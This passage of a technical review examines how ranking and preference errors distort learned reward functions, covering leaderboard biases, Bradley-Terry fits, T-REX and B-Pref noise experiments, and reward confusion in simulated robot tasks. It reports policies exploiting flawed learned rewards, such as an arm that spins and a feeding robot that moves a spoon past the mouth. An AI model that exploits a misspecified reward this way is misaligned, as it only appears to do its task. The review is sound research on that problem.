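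This supports using comparisons instead of ratings when labels come from different periods. When users give a thumbs-down, or vote "both are bad", they judge answers against what they have come to expect. If expectations rise in the same way, a reward model trained on two years of thumbs data could learn to score older answers higher merely because users were easier to please at the time.

Comparisons may still favour presentation over content. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. After adjusting for the model and other features of the text, they found that a typical difference (one standard deviation) in the use of bold text went with 11 percent higher odds of winning, and a typical difference in variety of vocabulary with 17 percent higher odds. The effect on a single vote is small: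 11 percent higher odds raise an even chance of winning to 53 percent. But adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

It is still unclear whether the influence of presentation on rankings is an error. A well-chosen bold phrase can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues found no clear sign that removing this influence brought the ranking closer to independent tests of ability, as it should if presentation were only a distraction. They recommend publishing the rankings both with and without the adjustment.

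Factual mistakes are easier to classify, and voters do miss them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. These numbers are too small to estimate how often this happens.

The top of a leaderboard can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003 percent of votes, or three in every 100,000, changed the leading model on Chatbot Arena. They looked for the worst case, so losing the same number of votes at random would rarely matter. The result mainly shows that the leading models were nearly tied. A ranking can reliably separate strong models from weak ones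 and still be a poor guide to which of the top two is better.

Companies can also raise their rank by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points, enough on the usual scale to imply a 64 percent win rate against an equal opponent. Experiments on the real leaderboard confirmed that submitting several versions helps even when the models are identical. Picking the luckiest score causes this error even if every vote is honest.

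## What a wrong rank does to the fitted reward

An algorithm fits a reward function to the ranking, no matter who ranked the demonstrations. The damage from a wrong comparison depends on which comparison is wrong and whether other comparisons correct the mistake or repeat it.

### Each comparison rules out half of the possible weights

The effect is easiest to see with a linear reward function, which multiplies each feature of a run by a weight and adds the results. For example, suppose a robot pours water into a cup. Its designers want it to fill the cup without rushing, and their true reward is 4 × (share poured) − 1 × (speed). The learner knows the two features but has to infer their weights, w₁ for the share poured and w₂ for speed, from a ranking of five runs.

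| Run | Share poured | Speed | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

If a judge ranks C above B, the learned reward has to give C the higher return. C poured 0.2 more and was 0.2 faster, so the weights must satisfy 0.2w₁ + 0.2w₂ > 0. On a chart of w₁ against w₂, this condition rules out everything on one side of a line through the origin. Every comparison rules out half of the chart in this way, and a wrong comparison rules out the half that contains the true weights.

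Brown and colleagues prove in the D-REX paper that randomly chosen comparisons exponentially shrink the set of possible reward weights. Seven comparisons are enough to remove 99 percent of the set. But if each comparison has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the true weights remain in the set after all seven only 48 percent of the time.

Real comparisons overlap, so some matter far more than others. The correct ranking of the pouring runs contains ten comparisons, but eight follow from the other two. E and D poured the same amount, so ranking E above D means w₂ must be negative. Ranking C above B then means w₁ must be larger than |w₂|.

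Now suppose two judges, Mia and Tom, each swap one neighbouring pair. Mia puts D above E, and Tom puts B above C. Each gets nine of the ten comparisons right, so each has a pairwise accuracy of 90 percent.

| Ranking, best first | Weight on speed | Weight on share poured | Preferred full pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: E, D, C, B, A | Negative | More than 1 times the size of w₂ | Slow |
| Mia: D, E, C, B, A | Positive | More than 1 times the size of w₂ | Fast |
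| Tom: E, D, B, C, A | Negative | 0.8 to 1 times the size of w₂ | Slow |

D and E differ only in speed, so a reward function can fit Mia's ranking only if it gives speed a positive weight. Suppose the trained robot can choose between a fast pour (0.9, 1.0), with a true return of 2.6, and a slow pour (0.9, 0.2), with a true return of 3.4. Every reward function that fits her ranking favours the fast pour. Mia misranked two runs whose true returns differ by only 0.3, but the robot loses 0.8 in true return because its policy pours faster than any of the demonstrations.

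Tom's ranking leaves the weight on speed negative, so the robot still pours slowly, but his mistake makes the speed penalty far too large relative to the weight on the share poured. The true weight on the share poured is four times the size of the weight on speed, whereas under Tom's ranking it is no larger than the weight on speed. Given a choice between run D and a very slow half-cup (0.5, 0.1), the robot would choose the half-cup, even though its true reward is 1.9 and run D's is 3.0.

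Neither mistake can be detected from a contradiction, because some pair of weights still explains all ten comparisons. No pair would have done so if a judge had swapped A and B, or C and D. The learner's remaining uncertainty doesn't reveal the mistakes either. Measured as an angle on the chart, the correct ranking and Mia's each leave 45 degrees of possible directions, while Tom's leaves only about 6, all of them wrong.

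A Bradley-Terry fit makes weights that contradict a comparison less probable instead of ruling them out. But when some weights explain every comparison, scaling them up pushes the loss towards zero, so long training has the same result as ruling out the others. Short training can also go wrong, because the faster runs in this set mostly poured more, so even the correct ranking initially increases the weight on speed.

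Errors in the reward can also add up over a run. Brown and colleagues prove that a policy will beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return by more than:

2‖ε‖/(1 − γ) + a term for imperfect policy training

Here ‖ε‖ is the largest error in any state's reward, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall has to exceed 200 times the largest error. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a policy may well beat the demonstrator even when the shortfall is smaller, but it shows why a small error that recurs at every step can matter.

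### Random flips shrink the gaps between returns

Suppose that a careful judge would prefer run A to run B with probability p, and that random slips flip a share e of all labels. A wins a recorded comparison if the judge prefers A and does not slip, or prefers B and slips:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the order:

q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

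If e is below one half, q and p are on the same side of one half, so the better run still wins more often. When e is one half, the two runs are equally likely to win, and when e is above one half, the worse run wins more often.

Ranking slips shrink the gaps between fitted returns. The table shows what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers from unlimited labels on a single pair when slips flip 15 percent of the labels.

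| True gap in return | True win rate | Recorded win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 66.2% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 81.7% | 1.49 |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 85.0% | 1.73 |

Large gaps shrink most, because no run can win more than 85 percent of its recorded comparisons, which limits the fitted gap to ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. If spilling a few drops has a true reward of -3 and breaking the glass has -10, the fitted reward puts the broken glass at most 1.73 below the drops, instead of 7. A policy weighing a small risk of breakage against a likely spill could then choose badly, even though the fitted reward ranks every outcome correctly.

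More labels sharpen the estimate of q but do not undo the shrinkage. Undoing it requires knowing e, and corrected losses divide by 1 − 2e, so they break down when half the labels are wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Flips also make each label less informative. Establishing the order of closely matched runs takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is twice as many at e = 0.15 and 25 times as many at e = 0.4. The theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* likewise requires more comparisons when labels are noisy.

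The derivation assumes that judges slip equally often on every pair. If they slip more often on long runs, for instance, the errors are related to the features, and the gaps in fitted reward shrink more between long runs than between short ones.

### A constant leaning enters the reward in full

*ABC-Align* (2026) uses a simple model of a biased judge. The true reward has weights w*, but the judge compares items using w* + μv, where v is the fixed direction of the bias and μ is its strength. The judge's labels still follow the Bradley-Terry model, but with the wrong weights, so a reward fitted to unlimited labels recovers w* + μv exactly.

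Mia's mistake could have come from such a leaning. If she weights speed 2 higher than the designers intended, her weights are 4 and +1 instead of 4 and −1. The five runs are then worth 0.9, 2.3, 3.3, 4.2 and 3.9 to her, which gives the ranking she produced. Having her rank another hundred runs would only give a more precise estimate of her +1 weight on speed. If she instead had the intended weights but accidentally got 15 percent of labels wrong, she would still rank E above D in about 55 percent of repeated comparisons, and enough repetitions would recover the correct order.

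A leaning can also affect only some of the judges. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an illustrative case in which raters produce 20 percent of the labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. This raises its overall win rate by 0.2 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If such an answer was evenly matched with another, its win rate rises from 50 to 53 percent, and the fitted reward difference between the two rises from 0 to 0.12.

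Hiring more raters would not reduce that 0.12. If the raters work in clusters and influence or resemble one another, it would not make the estimate much more precise either. For example, if raters worked in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 of them would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These figures are hypothetical because nobody has measured the correlation among such raters.

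Policy training can magnify a reward difference as small as 0.12. Developers usually train a language model to maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, giving one answer an extra reward of Δr multiplies its odds over another answer by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, an extra 0.12 more than triples those odds. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the actual effect could be smaller.

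### Judges with different aims

The errors described so far assume one true reward, but judges may also disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. For example, a judge's income is hidden context if the model's input contains only the prompt and the answers.

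Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks items by their Borda count, which is an item's average chance of beating another item chosen at random. When the loss is at its lowest, each item's average predicted win rate equals its average recorded win rate, because otherwise changing its score would lower the loss. The predicted average rises with the score, so the item with the higher recorded average must have the higher score.

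The same argument applies to a long list of items. Random flips multiply the gap between each item's average win rate and 50 percent by 1 − 2e, so the order of the averages doesn't change.

#### A small example

Five judges compare three ways of pouring: a fast pour F, a medium pour M, and M−, which is like M but slightly jerky. Three judges care most about speed and rank the pours F, M, M−. The other two care most about avoiding splashes and rank them M, M−, F. Every pair appears equally often in the training data.

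| Pour | Win rate against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| F | 60% against M, 60% against M− | 0.60 |
| M | 40% against F, 100% against M− | 0.70 |
| M− | 40% against F, 0% against M | 0.20 |

M gets the highest fitted score, even though three out of five judges prefer F to M. The fitted scores imply that M would beat F in 58 percent of comparisons, but it actually wins 40 percent. Each judge was consistent and made no mistakes.

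F would have come first if the dataset had not included M−, a slightly worse copy of M. M moved ahead of F because it wins every comparison with that copy. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is a particular risk with language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. The learned reward can then depend on how many of those versions happen to be in the dataset.

The result also depends on how the team prepares the labels. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting, for example, makes F win both of its contests and come first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that counts the contests each item wins. So taking majority votes to remove noise can change which behaviour the policy learns.

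Judges who understand the method can exploit it. Suppose the three who care about speed falsely report that M− is better than M. M's Borda count drops to 0.40 and M− rises to 0.50, so F wins with 0.60. These judges get the result they want by misreporting, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note Borda counts are known to reward.

#### Majorities and strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 percent of the total, and that the information annoys each of them by 1 unit but benefits each other user by 20 units. Including it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, yet the answer that includes it loses 80 percent of comparisons.

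A better algorithm cannot fully solve this with the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank items by their average value, because a comparison does not record how strongly a judge prefers one item to the other. But if judges' disagreements are random and equally spread for every item, the fitted order usually matches the order of average values.

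Average value is not clearly a better target. It helps low-income students in this example, but as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge, it would also give people with extreme preferences great influence. Borda counts favour options that most people find acceptable, which may be sensible when people exaggerate their preferences.

#### Evidence from helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed aims using HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in about half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the rest. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the full dataset. They then used each model to score a safe and a harmful answer to prompts designed to make chatbots misbehave.

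| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. The harmlessness labels may have been correct, but they competed with labels that rewarded a different quality. The prompts were chosen to make the two aims conflict, so the rate would probably be much lower in ordinary use. The test also covered only reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

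Mixed aims can be detected in the data. When the team fitted a model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, the answers themselves accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels, 77 percent with harmlessness labels and only 53 percent with both. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models that fit separate scores for each hidden group of raters, but warn that these models are notoriously hard to analyse. Collecting slightly more data from each rater may help. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater instead of one are enough to identify the different types of rater.

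#### When items share weights

The Borda result assumes that every item can have its own score. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared weights, so it can get a comparison wrong even when the raters got it right. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a linear reward model can rank an answer below one that every rater considered worse. This can happen when the two answers' features differ only slightly, because comparisons with larger differences can dominate the fit. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

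### Judges who rate decisions instead of outcomes

T-REX and most later methods assume that a judge prefers whichever clip contains more total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge this way. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, a car about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total because it contains no penalty yet, while the second contains a small one. Most people would still prefer the second, because the driver did the right thing.

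Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, the amount by which a clip's decisions reduce the best return that was still possible. When actions have predictable results:

regret = value of the start − (reward during the clip + value of the end)

The value of a state is the return a perfect player would collect from there. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and starts 10 steps from its goal, so the start has a value of −10. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal and reaches a state with a value of −8, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. In another, it takes two steps in the wrong direction and reaches a state with a value of −12, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The two clips have the same total reward because the robot loses 2 points in each.

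To test this, the team taught people a delivery game on a small grid and asked them to compare clips of a van. They kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who understood the task. The regret model predicted these choices with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Both models were far from perfect, which is unsurprising because the team designed the game so that the best move was hard to see.

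The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the total-reward model when samples of these comparisons were small, but both models did so when samples were large. The team had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which performed worse than random play without them.

Comparing complete runs can avoid the mismatch. If two runs start in the same state, continue to the end and involve no luck, the one with less regret also has more reward. When luck is involved, rankings by regret and by reward can differ, because someone judging the decisions may rank a foolish gamble low even when it earns a high reward.

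When outcomes depend on chance, ranking demonstrations by their results can fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning 11, while the safe option gives 0. The gamble is worth taking on average, but would not be if the prize were 9. A judge who always prefers the better result ranks winning above safety and safety above losing with either prize. The labels are all correct, but they are the same for both prizes, so they do not show whether the robot should gamble.

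#### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when judges respond to regret, a total-reward method learns the advantage of each action. An action's advantage is how much worse it is than the best one available, so the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative. If the estimate is exact, treating it as a reward does no harm, because a policy can collect the maximum total of 0 only by always choosing a best action. It can even speed up training, since the policy learns at once whether an action was good.

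Comparisons of equally long clips can't detect a constant added to the reward at every step, because it changes both totals by the same amount. But in the delivery game, adding 2 would turn the reward of −1 per step into +1, which would teach the van to avoid its destination and keep collecting points.

The size of this effect depends on loops, stretches of behaviour that end where they began. If a loop's total learned reward is positive, the policy can repeat it forever, but if every loop's total is negative, the policy will try to end the task. Knox and colleagues compared this approach with choosing the action with the highest advantage in 1,080 learning runs on small grids. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the loops' total rewards correctly predicted which would do better in 73.

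The wrong model of the judge was usually harmless in these tests, but it could make a policy avoid finishing its task or finish too early. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, reduces this problem. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead proposes influencing people to judge as the method assumes, partly because total reward is still the simpler model to learn from.

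### Sensitivity to a wrong model of the judge

No model of a judge will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small inaccuracy can cause a large error in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for methods that infer a reward from people's actions. Like methods that learn from rankings, these look for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.

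Hong and colleagues prove that when actions can vary continuously, any dataset and any assumed model leave room for a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error can exceed half of the largest possible value. The proof constructs this worst case by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset, and a real person's habits are unlikely to match the dataset so perfectly.

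Under a smoothness condition, the result is much better:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average difference between real and assumed behaviour)

The difference in behaviour is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c is larger when actions point more sharply to one reward. The condition roughly means that if a higher reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising the reward further never makes them switch back. Most people probably satisfy this condition in simple choices, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

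Their experimental results were consistent with the bound. They simulated people who overestimated their control or cared too much about immediate rewards, and also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the assumed model came closer to the players' behaviour, the error in the reward fell steadily. But each test had only one unknown number in the reward, such as the position of the landing pad, so the results give limited reassurance about neural networks with millions of weights. A small error in the weights can also have large consequences if the policy later operates in a different environment.

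The bound allows large errors when the model is badly wrong. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming that people were nearly rational did far more damage than the irrationality itself. One simulated person walked to a small nearby reward because they could see only a few steps ahead and didn't know about a larger one further away. A learner whose model included this short-sightedness could allow for it, but one that assumed good planning inferred that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable as the distant one.

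Judges also sometimes can't see one of the options properly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that assumes a fair comparison learns that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the choice looks like the worst possible one under the true reward, and the robot's estimate moves towards the opposite reward. Similarly, if Mia had watched the pouring robot on a video that cut off the bottom of the cup, she might have ranked a run that spilled above one that did not. A learner that assumed she had seen the spill would treat it as something she wanted.

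## How much ranking error reward learning tolerates

A wrong rank matters only if it leads to a worse policy. To measure the harm, researchers add errors to a correct ranking, fit a reward function to the result, train a policy on that reward and record the policy's true return. In one test, T-REX performed only slightly worse when 15 percent of pairs were in the wrong order. In other tests, a 10 percent error rate clearly hurt performance, and some policies failed even though every label was correct.

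### Swapping neighbouring runs in Hopper

Brown and colleagues took the nine poorest runs in their collection for Hopper, the one-legged robot, and ranked them by true return. They then added noise to the ranking by swapping randomly chosen neighbours. They repeated the experiment nine times at each noise level and averaged the results. Performance held up until about 15 percent of pairs were in the wrong order, then declined gradually.

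Nine runs form 36 pairs, so 15 percent means five or six wrong pairs. The errors were random, not systematic, and most were mild. Swapping neighbours reverses two runs with similar returns, and putting the worst run above the best takes at least eight swaps. A judge who sometimes mistook a terrible run for an excellent one could do more damage at the same pairwise accuracy.

Besides the learned reward, the agent also received the simulator's standard penalty for large joint forces, which ranking noise did not affect. That penalty alone does not make a robot move forward, so the policy still depended on the ranking, but it probably prevented some of the more extreme behaviour that a bad learned reward could have encouraged.

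### Atari runs ranked by crowd workers

The second test used real human errors. Brown and colleagues took the twelve recordings from each of their eight Atari games and showed them in pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers read a short description of the game's goal, watched two videos side by side and chose the better performance, or answered "Not Sure". The team collected six labels per pair and used the most common one. They dropped pairs where the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which left between 54 and 59 of each game's 66 pairs.

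| Game | Pairs kept | Correct | Score, crowd's ranks | Score, true ranks | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 54 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 | 1,332 |
| Breakout | 59 | 88.1% | 253.2 | 221.3 | 32 |
| Enduro | 58 | 58.6% | 0.03 | 586.8 | 84 |
| Hero | 58 | 77.6% | 2.5 | 0 | 13,235 |
| Pong | 54 | 79.6% | −13.0 | −2.0 | −6 |
| Q*bert | 58 | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,345.8 | 800 |
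| Seaquest | 56 | 80.4% | 655.3 | 747.3 | 600 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 | 600 |

With the crowd's ranks, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, compared with seven when the ranks were correct. The main text gives the workers' accuracy as 63 to 88 percent, but the appendix lists 58.6 percent for Enduro, the game with the worst collapse. The dropped pairs were probably the hardest to judge, so accuracy on all 66 pairs would probably have been lower.

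Each score again comes from the best of three trained policies, so small differences between the two score columns mean little. The higher score in Breakout is not evidence that the crowd's rankings of the runs were better than the game's.

#### Why accuracy does not predict the score

The workers ranked 34 pairs correctly in both Beam Rider and Enduro, and ranked only four more pairs wrong in Enduro. Yet the Beam Rider policy did as well as it had with true ranks, while the Enduro policy scored almost nothing.

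One likely reason is that some games require the policy to learn very little from the ranking. In the D-REX tests, an agent rewarded only for surviving did well in Beam Rider but scored nothing in Enduro. T-REX rescales its learned rewards to between 0 and 1 before training the policy, so the agent earns more reward the longer it survives. Even a nearly uninformative ranking may therefore produce a good score in Beam Rider, while Enduro needs a reward function that rewards good driving.

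Pong shows the opposite mismatch, with a ranking that was 79.6 percent correct but a policy that lost by far more points than the best demonstration. T-REX's reward function for Pong was already weak with true ranks, and the crowd's errors made it worse. Which pairs were wrong also matters, as in the pouring example, but Brown and colleagues do not list the 11 misjudged pairs.

Hero and Q*bert provide little evidence either way, because the Hero policy failed with true ranks too and the very high Q*bert score may again come from the trick described earlier.

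### Simulated judges with known faults

With human labels, it is hard to tell which kind of mistake harms learning. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaces the people with simulated judges that know the true reward and depart from it in one way at a time. One judge flips 10 percent of its answers. Another follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it often picks the wrong clip when two clips are close in reward. A third gives more weight to the end of each clip. A fourth skips pairs in which both clips are poor, and a fifth declares a tie when the clips are nearly equal.

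Two tasks involved walking robots, and the other two required a robot arm to press a button and to sweep an object into a target. Unlike in T-REX, the judge compared short clips of the policy during training. The algorithm repeatedly updated the reward function with new labels, trained the policy further and collected new clips.

Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect judge and with the two judges that skipped hard pairs or declared them ties. They often did poorly with the judge that flipped labels and the one that followed the Bradley-Terry model. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, labels from the judges that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect judge's full set of labels. A perfect judge has to name a winner even when the difference is tiny, which may push the fitted returns further apart than they should be.

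The Bradley-Terry judge produced poor results even though the fitting method assumes exactly the kind of mistake this judge makes. The errors would average out with unlimited labels, but the walking robots had only 500 to 2,000 comparisons to learn from, and the arm tasks 10,000 or 20,000. The feedback loop may have made the results worse, because an early error in the reward sends the policy towards unhelpful behaviour, which then supplies the clips for the next round of comparisons.

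Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, found a related problem at the start of training. In the standard method they tested, a robot first practises varied movements without a task, then switches to the learned reward. With 30 percent of labels wrong, performance fell sharply at the switch. The algorithm uses the learned reward to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Cheng and colleagues attribute the fall to errors in these estimates, which mislead the policy and erase what it gained from practice.

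#### Comparing the tolerance figures

T-REX tolerated 15 percent wrong pairs, while the *B-Pref* algorithms did poorly with 10 percent. These results are compatible because the errors were of different kinds. The T-REX errors came from swapping neighbours in a ranking, which mostly puts similar runs in the wrong order. *B-Pref* flipped 10 percent of labels at random, which affects obvious comparisons as often as close ones, so the algorithm sometimes trains on a label that ranks a robot lying on its back above one that is walking.

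In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained policies from recorded runs without fitting a separate reward function. On Quadruped, performance declined only gradually as they altered up to 20 percent of the labels, and their method still beat its rivals at that level. On Walker, a two-legged robot, performance stayed largely stable until the noise reached 20 percent. However, their procedure turned some clear preferences into ties instead of reversing them, so 20 percent noise in this test is milder than reversing 20 percent of the labels.

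The number of labels also affects these figures, because reward learning can tolerate a higher error rate with a large dataset than with a small one. Yang and colleagues found that cutting the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance on Quadruped by only about 10 percent, which suggests that their method had more labels than it needed.

### When most human labels contradict the simulator

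Yang and colleagues also checked human comparisons from two existing datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. People had compared clips of 100 time steps. They preferred the clip with the lower simulator reward in 60 percent of comparisons in one dataset and 55 percent in the other.

Both figures are worse than guessing, but not clearly so, because each dataset has only about 100 comparisons. Someone choosing by coin toss would contradict the simulator between 40 and 60 times out of 100 in about 96 percent of such experiments. The data show that these people's choices contain little information about the simulator's reward, but not that they preferred the worse clips.

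Yang and colleagues call the disagreement noise and conclude that poor labels limited their method's performance, but they did not test other explanations. The people may have been careless, or they may have been judging something different from what the simulator's reward measures. Suppose that in one clip the hand holds the pen close to the right position for most of the time and then drops it, while in another it starts badly but ends with the pen in place. Adding up the reward at each step could favour the first clip, but many people would choose the second because it ends in success.

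Knox and colleagues raised a similar problem about total reward. As in Coyne's three roles, whether such a label is an error depends on what it was meant to match.

Showing the same people the same pairs again, in a different order, would help separate the two explanations. People who had guessed would often change their answers, while people who had applied a different standard would mostly repeat them. Researchers could also test whether the state at the end of each clip predicts the choices better than total reward does.

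A good score on the pen task is weak evidence that these labels were useful. The new method scored 70.2 on one dataset and 89.0 on the other, and a rival called DPPO scored 76.3 and 75.1. Such scores might be possible even if the labels were close to random. Training from recorded runs can produce a competent policy even with a poor reward, because the algorithm discourages actions that do not appear in the recordings. Researchers call this effect "survival instinct", and Yang and colleagues used other datasets for their main tests to avoid it.

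To support their explanation, the team flipped or blurred labels on Quadruped and found that all the preference-based methods did badly once noise approached 50 percent. This confirms that random labels are harmful, but not that the labels for the robot hand were random.

### Correct labels and the wrong feature

A policy can fail even if the judge makes no mistakes. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so an agent may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for a similar mistake, in which the fitted reward function depends on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the training data.

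In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with three simulated robot tasks. They created runs of varying quality by adding noise to a well-trained policy, as in D-REX, and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs. They then tested each learned reward function on pairs from 60 new runs and used it to train a policy.

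| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward functions ordered new runs almost perfectly, yet two of the three policies nearly always failed. They failed because the training algorithm found behaviour that scored extremely well under the wrong reward function, not because the policies were poorly trained. In the reaching task, the failed policy earned a learned reward of 45.0, while a policy that usually succeeded earned only 3.4.

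In the feeding task, the learned reward function used the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Most training runs approached from the front, so moving the spoon backwards, towards the face, almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The function learned to reward moving backwards instead of getting close to the mouth. Both rules reward the same movement until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the learned rule then keeps rewarding the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

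The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the training runs, fast joint movement was associated with slightly higher reward, and the learned reward function gave speed a small positive weight. This weight had little effect on ordinary runs, but it produced a large reward for the policy, which spun much faster than any training run.

Removing irrelevant features such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not fix the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward function needed. Deleting suspicious inputs therefore does not always work.

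#### Adding label errors

Tien and colleagues then repeated the tests with imperfect judges similar to those in *B-Pref*, including one that flipped 10 percent of labels. Policy performance fell sharply, but the reward functions' accuracy on new pairs stayed high. With two of the imperfect judges, accuracy was at least as high as with the perfect judge, even though the policies were far worse. In one comparison, a reward function with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to a worse policy than a reward function that was trained on less data and had 98.5 percent accuracy.

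One of those two judges never gave a wrong label but skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. Skipping had been harmless or even helpful in *B-Pref*, possibly because the judge there saw new clips as the policy changed, so later labels could correct a mistake. Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons, so skipping pairs of poor runs removed information about which failures were worse, and the policy could drift into a region that the labels did not cover.

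The team also measured how closely the learned functions matched the true reward. Functions fitted to noisy labels were slightly closer to it than functions fitted to perfect labels on behaviour like that in the training data, but further from it on the behaviour that the policies produced. Checking the functions only on the original demonstrations would therefore have wrongly favoured those fitted to noisy labels.

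Missing information can do as much harm as label errors. In another version of the feeding test, the reward function received no information about the food. Success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The policy itself did not need that information, since one trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded in 99.0 percent of attempts.

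McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that the usual way of testing can hide such problems. Many experiments, including those in *B-Pref*, train the policy and the reward function together and report how well that policy performs. The same reward function may fail to train a new policy from scratch. T-REX and the tests by Tien and colleagues train policies from scratch, so they test more strictly whether the reward function captured the task.

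### Low test error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that accuracy on the training data's distribution cannot generally guarantee a good policy. They measure the policy's regret, which here means how far its true return falls below the best possible one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Knox and colleagues used the same word for something else, the quality of the decisions in a clip.)

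The argument has four steps:

1. Find a bad policy whose behaviour makes up less than a small share, ε, of the training data.
2. Consider a learned reward function that is exactly right everywhere else but gives this policy's behaviour the highest possible reward.
3. Its average error on the data is below ε, because it is wrong only on that rare share, and no single error can exceed the full range of the reward.
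4. The bad policy earns the maximum learned reward at every step, so no other policy can do better, and training may select it.

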